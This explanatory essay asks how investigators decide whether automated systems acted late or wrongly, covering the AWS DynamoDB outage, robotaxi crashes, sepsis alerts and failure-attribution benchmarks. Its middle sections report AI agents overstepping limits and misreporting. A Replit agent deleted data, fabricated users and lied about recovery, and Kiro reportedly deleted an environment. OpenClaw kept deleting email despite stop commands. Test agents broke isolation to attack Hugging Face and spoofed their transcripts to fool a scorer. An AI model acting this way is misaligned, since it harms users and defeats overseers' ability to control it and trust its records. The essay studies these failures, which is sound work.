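Enactor A's decision to apply plan 110 was stale by the time it took effect. The specification required A to apply the plan because it was newer than the one in force when A checked. When the change took effect, plan 145 was in force and the same check would have failed. Calling the decision late would be misleading, because plan 110 had no deadline and Howard says his team doesn't mind which Enactor makes progress as long as one does. A faster Enactor would still have avoided the outage, because plan 145 would then have replaced plan 110 in the normal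 way. Shortening the delay would make a recurrence less likely, while repeating the check as part of the write would stop an old plan from replacing a newer one.

The clean-up also relied on an outdated assumption. Deleting very old plans is safe only if none is in use, which was true at step 4 but false after step 5. According to Howard, the designers had accepted that an Enactor might briefly put back a slightly older plan, since the next update would correct it. They hadn't considered that the plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete. Blocking either the overwrite or the deletion would therefore have prevented the outage.

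### Two log entries that both look correct

Suppose the Enactors' log had contained only the check and the write, as "plan 110 is newer than the plan in force" and "plan 110 applied". Both entries would be true, and an investigator would conclude that the Enactor had checked its plan and then done what the check allowed. A clean-up entry, "deleted plan 110, 35 versions old", would look just as harmless.

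Adding times to the first two entries would reveal a long gap between them, which would be suspicious but would not prove a fault, since the Planner might have written no new plans in the meantime. Recording the number of the plan that the write replaced would prove it. An entry reading "plan 110 applied, replacing plan 145" shows the error regardless of clock accuracy, because version numbers give an order, as Lamport's counters do. The clean-up's entry would also need the number of the plan in force when it deleted plan 110. The investigator would still want the times, to find out how long A had been waiting and which failed attempts had delayed it.

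AWS's logs were hard to use. Howard says that engineers had added lines over the years for other purposes, so the logs weren't a good audit trail for a timing problem. His team had to line up megabytes of entries from three systems. The DNS records also had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed down tired people in the middle of the night.

The team later gave the three logs and the program's code to Amazon Q, an AI assistant. Amazon Q placed the first failure at 06:49:33 UTC, but the outage had begun at 06:48, so it had found an effect rather than the cause. Its answer still narrowed the search to the right few minutes. Commentators on the outage could also mistake an effect for the cause. In InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, the engineer Yan Cui points out that the DNS failure was only the first symptom.

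The original design passed in a mathematical model that the team built afterwards, but the running code had drifted from that design in small details. The Enactors may therefore have followed their code exactly and still departed from their specification, which leaves open which of the two their actions should be compared against.

### Fifteen hours of knock-on failures

AWS's engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. Pacific time, 50 minutes after it began, and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. The transcript of Howard's talk gives the time to find the cause as 15 minutes, possibly a mishearing of "50". Hundreds of alarms had gone off, and the one that pointed directly at the cause got lost among them. The engineers' recovery tools also depended on a working Enactor.

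The outage then led to a clear case of late action. AWS manages its physical servers through leases that the management software has to keep renewing, and many of these expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all. Renewing them was the right action, but there were so many that each attempt timed out before it finished, and the retries made the queue longer. Engineers cleared the backlog by limiting new work and restarting machines, and restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

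At 5:30 a.m. another automated system began taking healthy equipment out of service. It removed anything that failed a health check, and some checks failed only because network settings for new servers hadn't arrived yet. These removals were correct by the system's own rule but wrong by the standard of a competent engineer, who would have left the equipment alone knowing about the backlog. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off part of the automatic response at 9:36. The outage had three main failures, and a single verdict would cover at most one of them.

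### Agents that deleted data

Public records of incidents involving AI agents are usually much less detailed. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. Huang (2026) recounts in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that Lemkin set limits and wrote the most important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and made up four thousand users to hide the damage. It then falsely told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable.

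Deleting the records was the wrong decision, and its timing would have made little difference. Timing matters more for the recovery. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false answer about recovery, he might have given up on data he could still restore. Huang's account doesn't include times for the deletion, its discovery or the restoration, so it doesn't show how much delay the false answer caused.

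The second case is disputed. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours.

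Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the interruption brief and says no customer asked about it. In a statement reported in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the company said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

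Both accounts can be true, because the misconfigured role explains why a deletion could take effect but not why the agent chose to delete anything. If the Financial Times is right, the role and the agent's choice were both but-for causes of the incident. Amazon has since required a second engineer to review access to live systems, a safeguard that was missing before, according to The Decoder. This fixes the permissions but doesn't settle whether Kiro's choice was reasonable given the information it had.

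To settle that, an investigator would need the engineer's request, the information Kiro had about the environment, and its proposed plan. Neither account gives the time of discovery, so it is unclear how much of the reported 13 hours passed before the engineers noticed the deletion and how much they spent rebuilding.

In the third case, a Meta researcher named Yue let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. According to Huang, she told it to suggest deletions but "don't take action until I tell you to". OpenClaw began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it kept deleting messages until she shut down the process by hand.

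Huang reports that the agent's memory system had dropped her standing instruction not to delete, so the deletions may have been consistent with the text the model still had. The system as a whole still failed, because it should have kept that instruction, but her account points to repairing the memory rather than the model's judgement.

Yue judged the situation correctly, but her commands didn't take effect. At least two explanations fit. The commands may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current run, which would be a delivery fault, or the model may have received them and carried on, which would be a series of wrong decisions. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the time each command reached the model and the number of messages deleted after that. A record that she had sent the commands would show only that a person was trying to intervene.

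### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left far better records. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into practice software through a specified weakness. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate reconstruction, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices to produce it.

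They had a copy of the board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

The investigators did not have most of this material at first. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to an agent in that set. A larger check by OpenAI put the set's coverage at roughly 30 per cent. OpenAI then searched for any agent that had used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. Without the first test, they could have unknowingly based their account of the attack on a minority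 of its participants.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time stamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it couldn't recover these within the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. To check the method, METR hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 90 per cent within about a minute, but the worst was off by nine hours.

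These known times tend to cluster, so the test probably overstates the method's accuracy where they are sparse. The reconstructed times are accurate enough to show hundreds of agents turning to Hugging Face on 11 July, but not to reliably order two actions that different agents took 30 seconds apart, unless one agent had read a message that the other wrote.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, also contained falsified actions. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and some found a way to display one command while running another. In one transcript, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR found was a small, obvious test. METR thinks large-scale falsification would probably have left some partly successful attempts behind, but it couldn't rule out subtler cases.

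Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but this only partly explains why the attack ended, because activity had already fallen sharply by then. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC the day before. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them.

METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early reports, such as one in July (Fortune, 2026), described them looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's data. METR used an AI model to label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most had both motives. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about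 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent.

METR had no time to check these labels closely. The model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models behind the attack, although it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful code change under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously.

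OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry and could remove confidential material from the report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official start as 26 June but says nearly all of its data began on 7 July. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called for the kind of access the NTSB gets. The restriction matters most for questions of delay, because OpenAI's monitoring and response were outside METR's scope. The account of how slowly the company reacted therefore comes mainly from the company.

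### Late detection and late notification

| Date in 2026 | Event, mostly from OpenAI's report |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken over a shared internal service |
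| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links it to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI detected the activity six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. By then, detection was too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could still limit other harm, because agents had gone on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

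The events on the earlier dates involved decisions as well as delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into the network, but the advice was still to let the run continue. That looks like a wrong decision, though stopping the run would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came from agents launched on or after 7 July.

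The decision to resume testing on 7 July mattered more. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about and wiped the old board. But it says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the board existed or understand what it meant, although responders had identified it on 27 June and another team had seen board activity in May. Judged against a company that passes on its own warnings, those leaders should have had this information. OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An independent investigator could test whether hindsight was needed by showing the warnings available on 7 July to people who don't know what followed.

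The delays are easier to separate in a 2026 incident involving an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The act took place on 18 June, the discovery in August and the notification on 10 September, 84 days after the act. The discovery is dated only to the month, so detection took somewhere between 44 and 74 days, and notification another 10 to 40.

Even at the lower figure, detection took more than half of the time. Better monitoring could shorten detection, but the delay between discovery and notification depends on who has to approve a report and how sure they must be before sending it. A form with only an incident date and a report date would combine the two delays. The three dates don't show whether the original act was a wrong decision. Determining that requires a record of the information the system had on 18 June.

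### A model's own explanation

Unlike the Enactors, many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*, and they can also answer questions afterwards. Both are evidence, but neither is necessarily an accurate account of why the agent acted.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete models' written reasoning is. They added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse. But if a model can leave out what changed its answer, an investigator can't rule out an influence just because the log doesn't mention it.

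Written reasoning is more useful for establishing what information a model had. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This doesn't explain why agents attacked anyway, but it shows that at least this agent had received the limit. For that agent, an investigator can then rule out a missing instruction, which was a real possibility with OpenClaw.

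There are also reasons to think these agents weren't disguising their reasoning. METR searched for agents that wrote misleading reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, even though many aimed to falsify the record of their actions. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, which should reduce the pressure to make that reasoning look good.

A model's later explanation of a decision is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, because the model has to construct it from whatever information it still has. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the textbook method of carrying the one.

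An agent may also have lost the relevant memory. METR found one that came across messages it had written before its system reset and didn't remember sending them. No one could question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Replit agent made a false claim about recovery that anyone could check.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious. The agents' actions provide some evidence of their motives. They had worked out how to generate correct answers to their tests two days before they attacked Hugging Face, so they had little reason to attack it only for the answers. Some may still have hoped to find a legitimate solution to copy, but the order of events supports METR's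 view that the scorer was the main target.

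## How fast a competent response would have been

An action is late only if it could have taken effect sooner. How much sooner depends on whether it is compared with the fastest response the equipment physically allows, the system's specification, or the time a competent person would have needed.

Suppose an automated car on a motorway is closing at 30 km/h on a slower car, which starts to move into its lane 12 metres ahead. The automated car begins braking 0.8 seconds later and hits it. The table is based on the assumption that braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. The specification is invented, and the figure for a human driver comes from a United Nations regulation.

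| Standard | Time before braking begins | Gap needed to avoid a crash | Verdict on braking at 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | None | 7.0 m | Late |
| Specification | 0.5 s | 11.1 m | Late |
| Competent human | 1.15 s | 16.5 m | Not late |

Real sensors and software also take time, so the physical limit is slightly more than 7 metres. The car in the example needed 13.6 metres to stop and had 12.

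### The driver in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes it as the first regulation for a system that does all the driving for part of a trip. The regulation includes both specific rules and a general standard based on a human driver. In the copy published by Lexploria, a legal research site, the rule on cars that cut in applies only if, among other conditions, their sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Where the regulation has no specific rule, the system must limit risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

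The regulation offers two mathematical models of that driver. Engineers run a model through a simulated traffic situation, and if the modelled driver crashes, they can class the crash as unpreventable. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) explains how both models handle a car that cuts in.

The simpler model measures the driver's response time from when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, which gives the 1.15 seconds in the table. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding at their current speeds. The regulation gives no source for these values, although a Japanese carmakers' association has published some background.

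The other model represents a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. In the text of the regulation published by UNECE, a UN commission, this driver also has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, but it can start much earlier. The model first checks whether the other car, at its current sideways speed, would enter the lane before the driver had passed it. It then compares the gap with the distance needed to stop safely. Braking ranges from very gentle up to 4 m/s², or up to 6 m/s² if a crash is close.

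This model can require braking in response to very slight sideways movement. Suppose the driver is doing 90 km/h and a car 50 metres ahead is doing 60. If both cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.6 metres apart sideways, the formulas require braking at 4 m/s² once the other car drifts towards the driver's lane at about 0.22 metres per second. Many drivers drift that fast without changing lanes.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a US study that had put cameras and radar in more than 3,000 volunteers' cars. In each case a slower car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking, held the car at a constant speed and let each model take over. The simpler model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three cases. The other model braked substantially earlier than the volunteers.

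The researchers conclude that the simpler model falls short of a competent and careful driver and that the other seems overly careful. Their sample probably makes the volunteers look somewhat better than ordinary drivers, because it contains only people who avoided a crash and excludes those who were distracted or who steered instead of braking. The researchers also counted a volunteer's response as starting once the car slowed at 0.2 m/s², which can happen when a driver lifts a foot off the accelerator. Still, real people avoided three crashes that the simpler model did not, which is a serious problem for a model used to decide which crashes nobody could have prevented.

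Future rules may let manufacturers choose the driver model. A proposed guidance text listed by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would count as better than another. After a crash, an investigator would have to find out which driver model the manufacturer had used, and should check whether a different one would have changed the verdict.

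### When the clock starts

Laboratory studies usually measure response time from a clear signal, such as a light coming on, but traffic often has no such signal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a solution that Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022, which is to measure from when the driver first sees evidence that conflicts with what they expected. The driver revises their beliefs as more of this evidence arrives and responds once there is enough.

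Information theory measures the surprise of an event as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the observer gave it beforehand. If a driver thinks there is an even chance that the car ahead will brake at a junction, its brake lights carry 1 bit of surprise. On an open motorway, where the driver might put the chance at one in a thousand, the same lights carry about 10 bits. So the starting point for timing a response depends on the driver's expectations as well as on what the other car does.

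Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses this approach in a model called NIEON, for "Non-Impaired, with Eyes always on the cONflict". It represents a sober driver who never looks away from the danger, which is a demanding standard because real drivers are sometimes tired or looking elsewhere. Unlike Regulation 157's fixed 0.375 metres, a clock based on surprise requires the analyst to decide what a reasonable driver would have expected. Starting the clock half a second later is as lenient on a slow system as allowing it another half-second to respond.

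### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also reports that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

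Waymo's post gives no response time for the car or the modelled driver, but the speeds allow an estimate of the difference. If both braked at 7 m/s², the car started braking about 0.3 seconds sooner, which is a plausible and fairly modest advantage. If the modelled driver needed one second to respond, the car needed about 0.7.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman accepts that such models are useful but objects to where they begin. The comparison measures the reaction to a child who has already appeared, and leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly beforehand, with children about and parents dropping them off. He makes the same point about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door that month. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver might have expected the door to open if someone had just parked.

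Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching her, because 15² is only 225.

| Approach speed | Response | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Waymo's car | Under 6 mph (Waymo's figure) |
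| 17 mph | Waymo's modelled human | About 14 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| 15 mph | As fast as Waymo's car | Stops short (calculated) |
| 11 mph | As slow as the modelled human | About 5 mph (calculated) |

The calculated rows assume that the girl appeared when the car was the same distance away, and that the car braked equally hard from the same point on the road. This slightly overstates the impact speeds of the slower cars, which would have travelled less far before braking. By this estimate, a person who had already slowed to 11 mph would have hit her no harder than the robotaxi did, despite reacting more slowly. Waymo's comparison supports the claim that its car reacted faster than an attentive person would have, but not that a careful person would have hit her harder, because a careful person might have approached more slowly.

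We can't tell from the speed limit alone how slowly a careful driver would have gone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March, places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The car was therefore within the limit where it hit the student. It may also have obeyed the 15 mph limit, since gentle acceleration could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph over that distance.

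The NTSB's account also suggests that the robotaxi might have missed the girl, even without stopping, if it had arrived a moment later. She got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly in front of that car, from the robotaxi's left. The robotaxi hit her near its front-right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path.

NHTSA and the NTSB both began investigations soon after the crash. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 28 January to examine whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). This question concerns the car's approach, which Waymo's model leaves out. NHTSA also noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. As of March, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. It had confirmed the speed of 17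 mph but given no impact speed, so the figure of "under 6 mph" comes only from Waymo.

NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact, the paths its software had planned and predicted, and any delay in remote assistance. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but not the answers. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the January investigation but reported no outcome.

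### Changing the standard partway through

An analysis can also apply different standards to different stages of a crash, as Koopman finds in the technical report on the Cruise crash. By his reading, the report's standard is first a super-proficient robot, then a naive robot, an immature robot, a reasonable human, and finally an immature robot again. The table compares his reading with the verdicts that two consistent standards would probably produce.

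| Stage | Standard implied by the report, according to Koopman | Careful human throughout | Capable machine throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car speeds up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk | Robot that can trust its own prediction | Wrong, since the law requires slowing down | Arguably sound, since the prediction was correct |
| It doesn't foresee another car hitting her | Naive robot | Debatable | Wrong, since it had predicted paths that could meet |
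| It brakes too late to avoid her | Human who could not have reacted in time | Depends on when the clock starts | Late or wrong |
| It moves off with her underneath | Immature robot that could not interpret its camera | Wrong | Wrong |

If either standard is applied to every stage, the car fails at least twice, and moving off is wrong under both standards. The car can be excused at every stage only if the standard is chosen separately for each one.

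In the braking stage, too, the moment from which a response is timed matters more than its speed. The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, which was also the deadline for the brake command. If a human driver's response is timed from that moment, and Regulation 157's 1.15 seconds is a fair estimate, the driver would have braked 0.37 seconds after hitting her. The robotaxi took 0.53 seconds, which looks fast by comparison. But the other car had struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. With the same response time, a driver who took that first collision as the first surprising evidence would have braked 1.75 seconds before contact, almost a second before the deadline.

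The delays in Regulation 157 are for drivers responding to cars that cut in, so they are only a rough guide to a case like this. Cruise's staff called it unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and the investigators' report includes the phrase "insane hypothetical". Yet according to the technical report, at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. An investigator can keep the judgment from shifting in this way by deciding in advance what standard to apply and when to start measuring the response time.

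### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

In medicine, the competent human is often already treating the patient. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, which sells health-record software to hospitals, offers a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (NEJM AI, 2024), Kamran and colleagues tested the model on about 77,000 adult hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

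They measured how often the model scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

| Scores included | Patient with sepsis ranked higher |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

A blood culture is a test for infection in the blood, so ordering one usually means that a doctor already suspects something serious. The tests and treatments then added to the patient's record reflect that suspicion, and the model can use them. This probably explains much of its high score over whole stays.

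Suppose a doctor orders a culture at 11:00, the model raises an alert at 14:00 and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 17:00. The alert is correct and three hours early when judged against the criteria. But if the hospital bought the model to warn doctors before they suspected sepsis, the alert was due by 11:00 and came three hours late. If the purpose was to get antibiotics started sooner and nobody had given them yet, the alert might still have helped.

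Delivering the alert faster would have done little to meet the 11:00 deadline. Before the culture, the model did barely better than guessing, so it usually had no reliable prediction to deliver. The hospital would need a model that detects sepsis from earlier signs, and those may not be in the record, because a doctor can see that a patient looks unwell before anyone enters a measurement. The percentages are averages from one hospital system, so they can't show whether a particular patient's alert came early enough. Epic has also revised the model, and a new version needs its own test against the time of the doctor's first action.

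### Should a machine be held to human speed?

Investigators can use measured response times to determine how long a person would have taken, but not whether a machine should be allowed the same time. The argument for holding machines to human speed is that society already accepts the risk from competent drivers, so a machine that matches them adds no new danger. Manufacturers can also meet that standard, whereas no system on sale would pass if every physically avoidable crash counted as a failure.

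The main objection to a human benchmark is that it can excuse delays a machine does not need. Software that recognised a danger in 0.1 seconds and then deliberately waited a second, as Uber's did in Tempe, would still start braking sooner than the simpler driver model in Regulation 157. The regulation requires performance "at least to the level" of a competent driver, which is a minimum, so a manufacturer that meets it may still have left out an inexpensive improvement that would have prevented the crash.

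Reaction speed is also only part of competence. Koopman pointed out to Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. A standard that copies only human reaction time lets the machine react as slowly as a person without requiring the foresight that people use to compensate. A fairer test would compare the whole drive, including the approach speed, although a model of caution is harder to validate than a model of braking.

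Competent drivers also vary in how quickly they respond. Suppose they take between 0.9 and 1.5 seconds to brake in some situation, and a machine takes 1.2. The machine is slower than some of them and faster than others, and measurement can't settle which of them should set the legal standard for competence. An investigator can still report what share of drivers would have braked in time.

For some systems, human speed is not a useful standard. No person could have examined the stolen-password transfer and blocked it in the ten seconds before the money left, so a fraud system judged by that standard could never be late. The bank bought the software because people are too slow for the job, so the sensible standard is the response time the vendor promised.

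## Experiments on replaying failures and finding the deciding error

After settling on a comparison standard, an investigator still has to decide which choice to compare with it. An AI agent may make a hundred choices before it fails, and correcting one of them might have been enough to prevent the failure. Finding that choice by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. They call the task *automated failure attribution*, which means using the record of a failed run to identify the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error.

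### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the definition of a decisive error that most later work uses. It applies to systems in which several agents take turns, one per step. A mistake is decisive if the failed run would succeed once that action was replaced with a correct one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to follow correctly. If a run has several such mistakes, the earliest counts.

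The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed attempts to answer questions that often require web searches or reading files. In 126 "algorithm-generated" runs, a program assembled the team of agents, and each run has at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs are "hand-crafted" and come from Magentic-One, a system that engineers designed by hand. Some of them last 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. They settled doubtful cases by discussion, so each label is their shared judgement of what would have rescued the run, which nobody tested by rerunning it.

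The researchers tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent that made the mistake, with 53.5 per cent accuracy. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2 per cent, compared with an average of about 11.6 per cent for random guessing across the same two sets of runs. On the longest logs, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

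### Accuracy in late 2026

Newer methods try to separate the error that caused a failure from the later steps that passed it on. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model graph the dependencies between steps, choose a suspect step, and estimate how correcting its neighbours would change the outcome. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how a mistake spreads and where agents get stuck repeating themselves, which leaves at most four candidates. A model then judges which repair would have made the run succeed.

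Simply asking a newer model works about as well. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent commercial models this way.

| Method | Correct step, algorithm-generated | Correct step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step, GPT-4o, no answer given | 15.3% | 8.8% |
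| Wang and colleagues, average of six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, plain prompt, Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, plain prompt, Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues' method uses the correct answer to the task, which Liao and colleagues withhold. Zheng and colleagues' scores on the hand-crafted runs are all multiples of one twenty-eighth, so they apparently tested 28 of the 58 runs, and Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by a single run. With so few runs, a score of 39 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 24 to 58 per cent. Newer models don't always help. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, their score on hand-crafted runs fell from 32.8 to 24.6 per cent.

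Scores are much higher on a larger dataset, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the dataset's creators produced 12,326 failed runs by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if it failed, so the location of the decisive error is known. *DeFA* (2026) reports that even the simple step-by-step method finds this error in 66 to 72 per cent of the text runs, depending on the model, but names the right kind of error in only 24 to 28 per cent. A single planted error in an otherwise sound run is probably easier to find than the cause of a natural failure, where several agents may have made mistakes.

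An operator with thousands of failed runs can already use these tools. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their weak methods correctly identified the agent in Magentic-One that caused the most failures. That result is little help to someone investigating one accident. A method that finds the exact step a third or half of the time can suggest where to look first, but it can't establish who was at fault.

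Knowing the outcome may distort a model's judgement, as it does people's. *CoLFA* (2026) prompts a model to assess each action by the information available at that step, but the prompt also includes information about the outcome. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the reference answer from every method it tests. This removes some of the hindsight, but a model may still infer from the task that the run failed.

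### What the models encode

A model that answers poorly may be unable to detect the failing step, or may detect it but not report it. Zheng and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations in seven small open models. They ran each transcript through a model, extracted the internal activations at the end of every step, and trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, on these activations to identify the failing step.

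The probes found the right step more often than any of three prompting methods, for every model and on both parts of Who&When. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompting method found 14.3 per cent of the failing steps in algorithm-generated runs, while the probe found 47.6 per cent, close to Opus 5's score when answering directly.

The researchers then studied *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. Some heads gave most weight to the failing step, while others had the most influence on the answer. Feeding a signal from the first group into the second raised the Qwen model's score to 30.2 per cent. This supports the view that the model had useful information that was not reflected in its answers.

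Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, which may overstate what the model knows. Unlike the prompted models, the probes were trained on labelled failures, so a probe could have picked up on something that often accompanies a labelled step, such as its position in the log. An investigator could still use the technique on a closed system's log, because the probed model only has to read the transcript and need not be the one that failed.

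### Time as a step number

These benchmarks cannot show that an action was late. The *t* in Zhang and colleagues' definition counts turns, so step 12 gets the same label whether it took a second or an hour. For one of the systems *BLADE* uses, the label gives only an agent and a round of debate.

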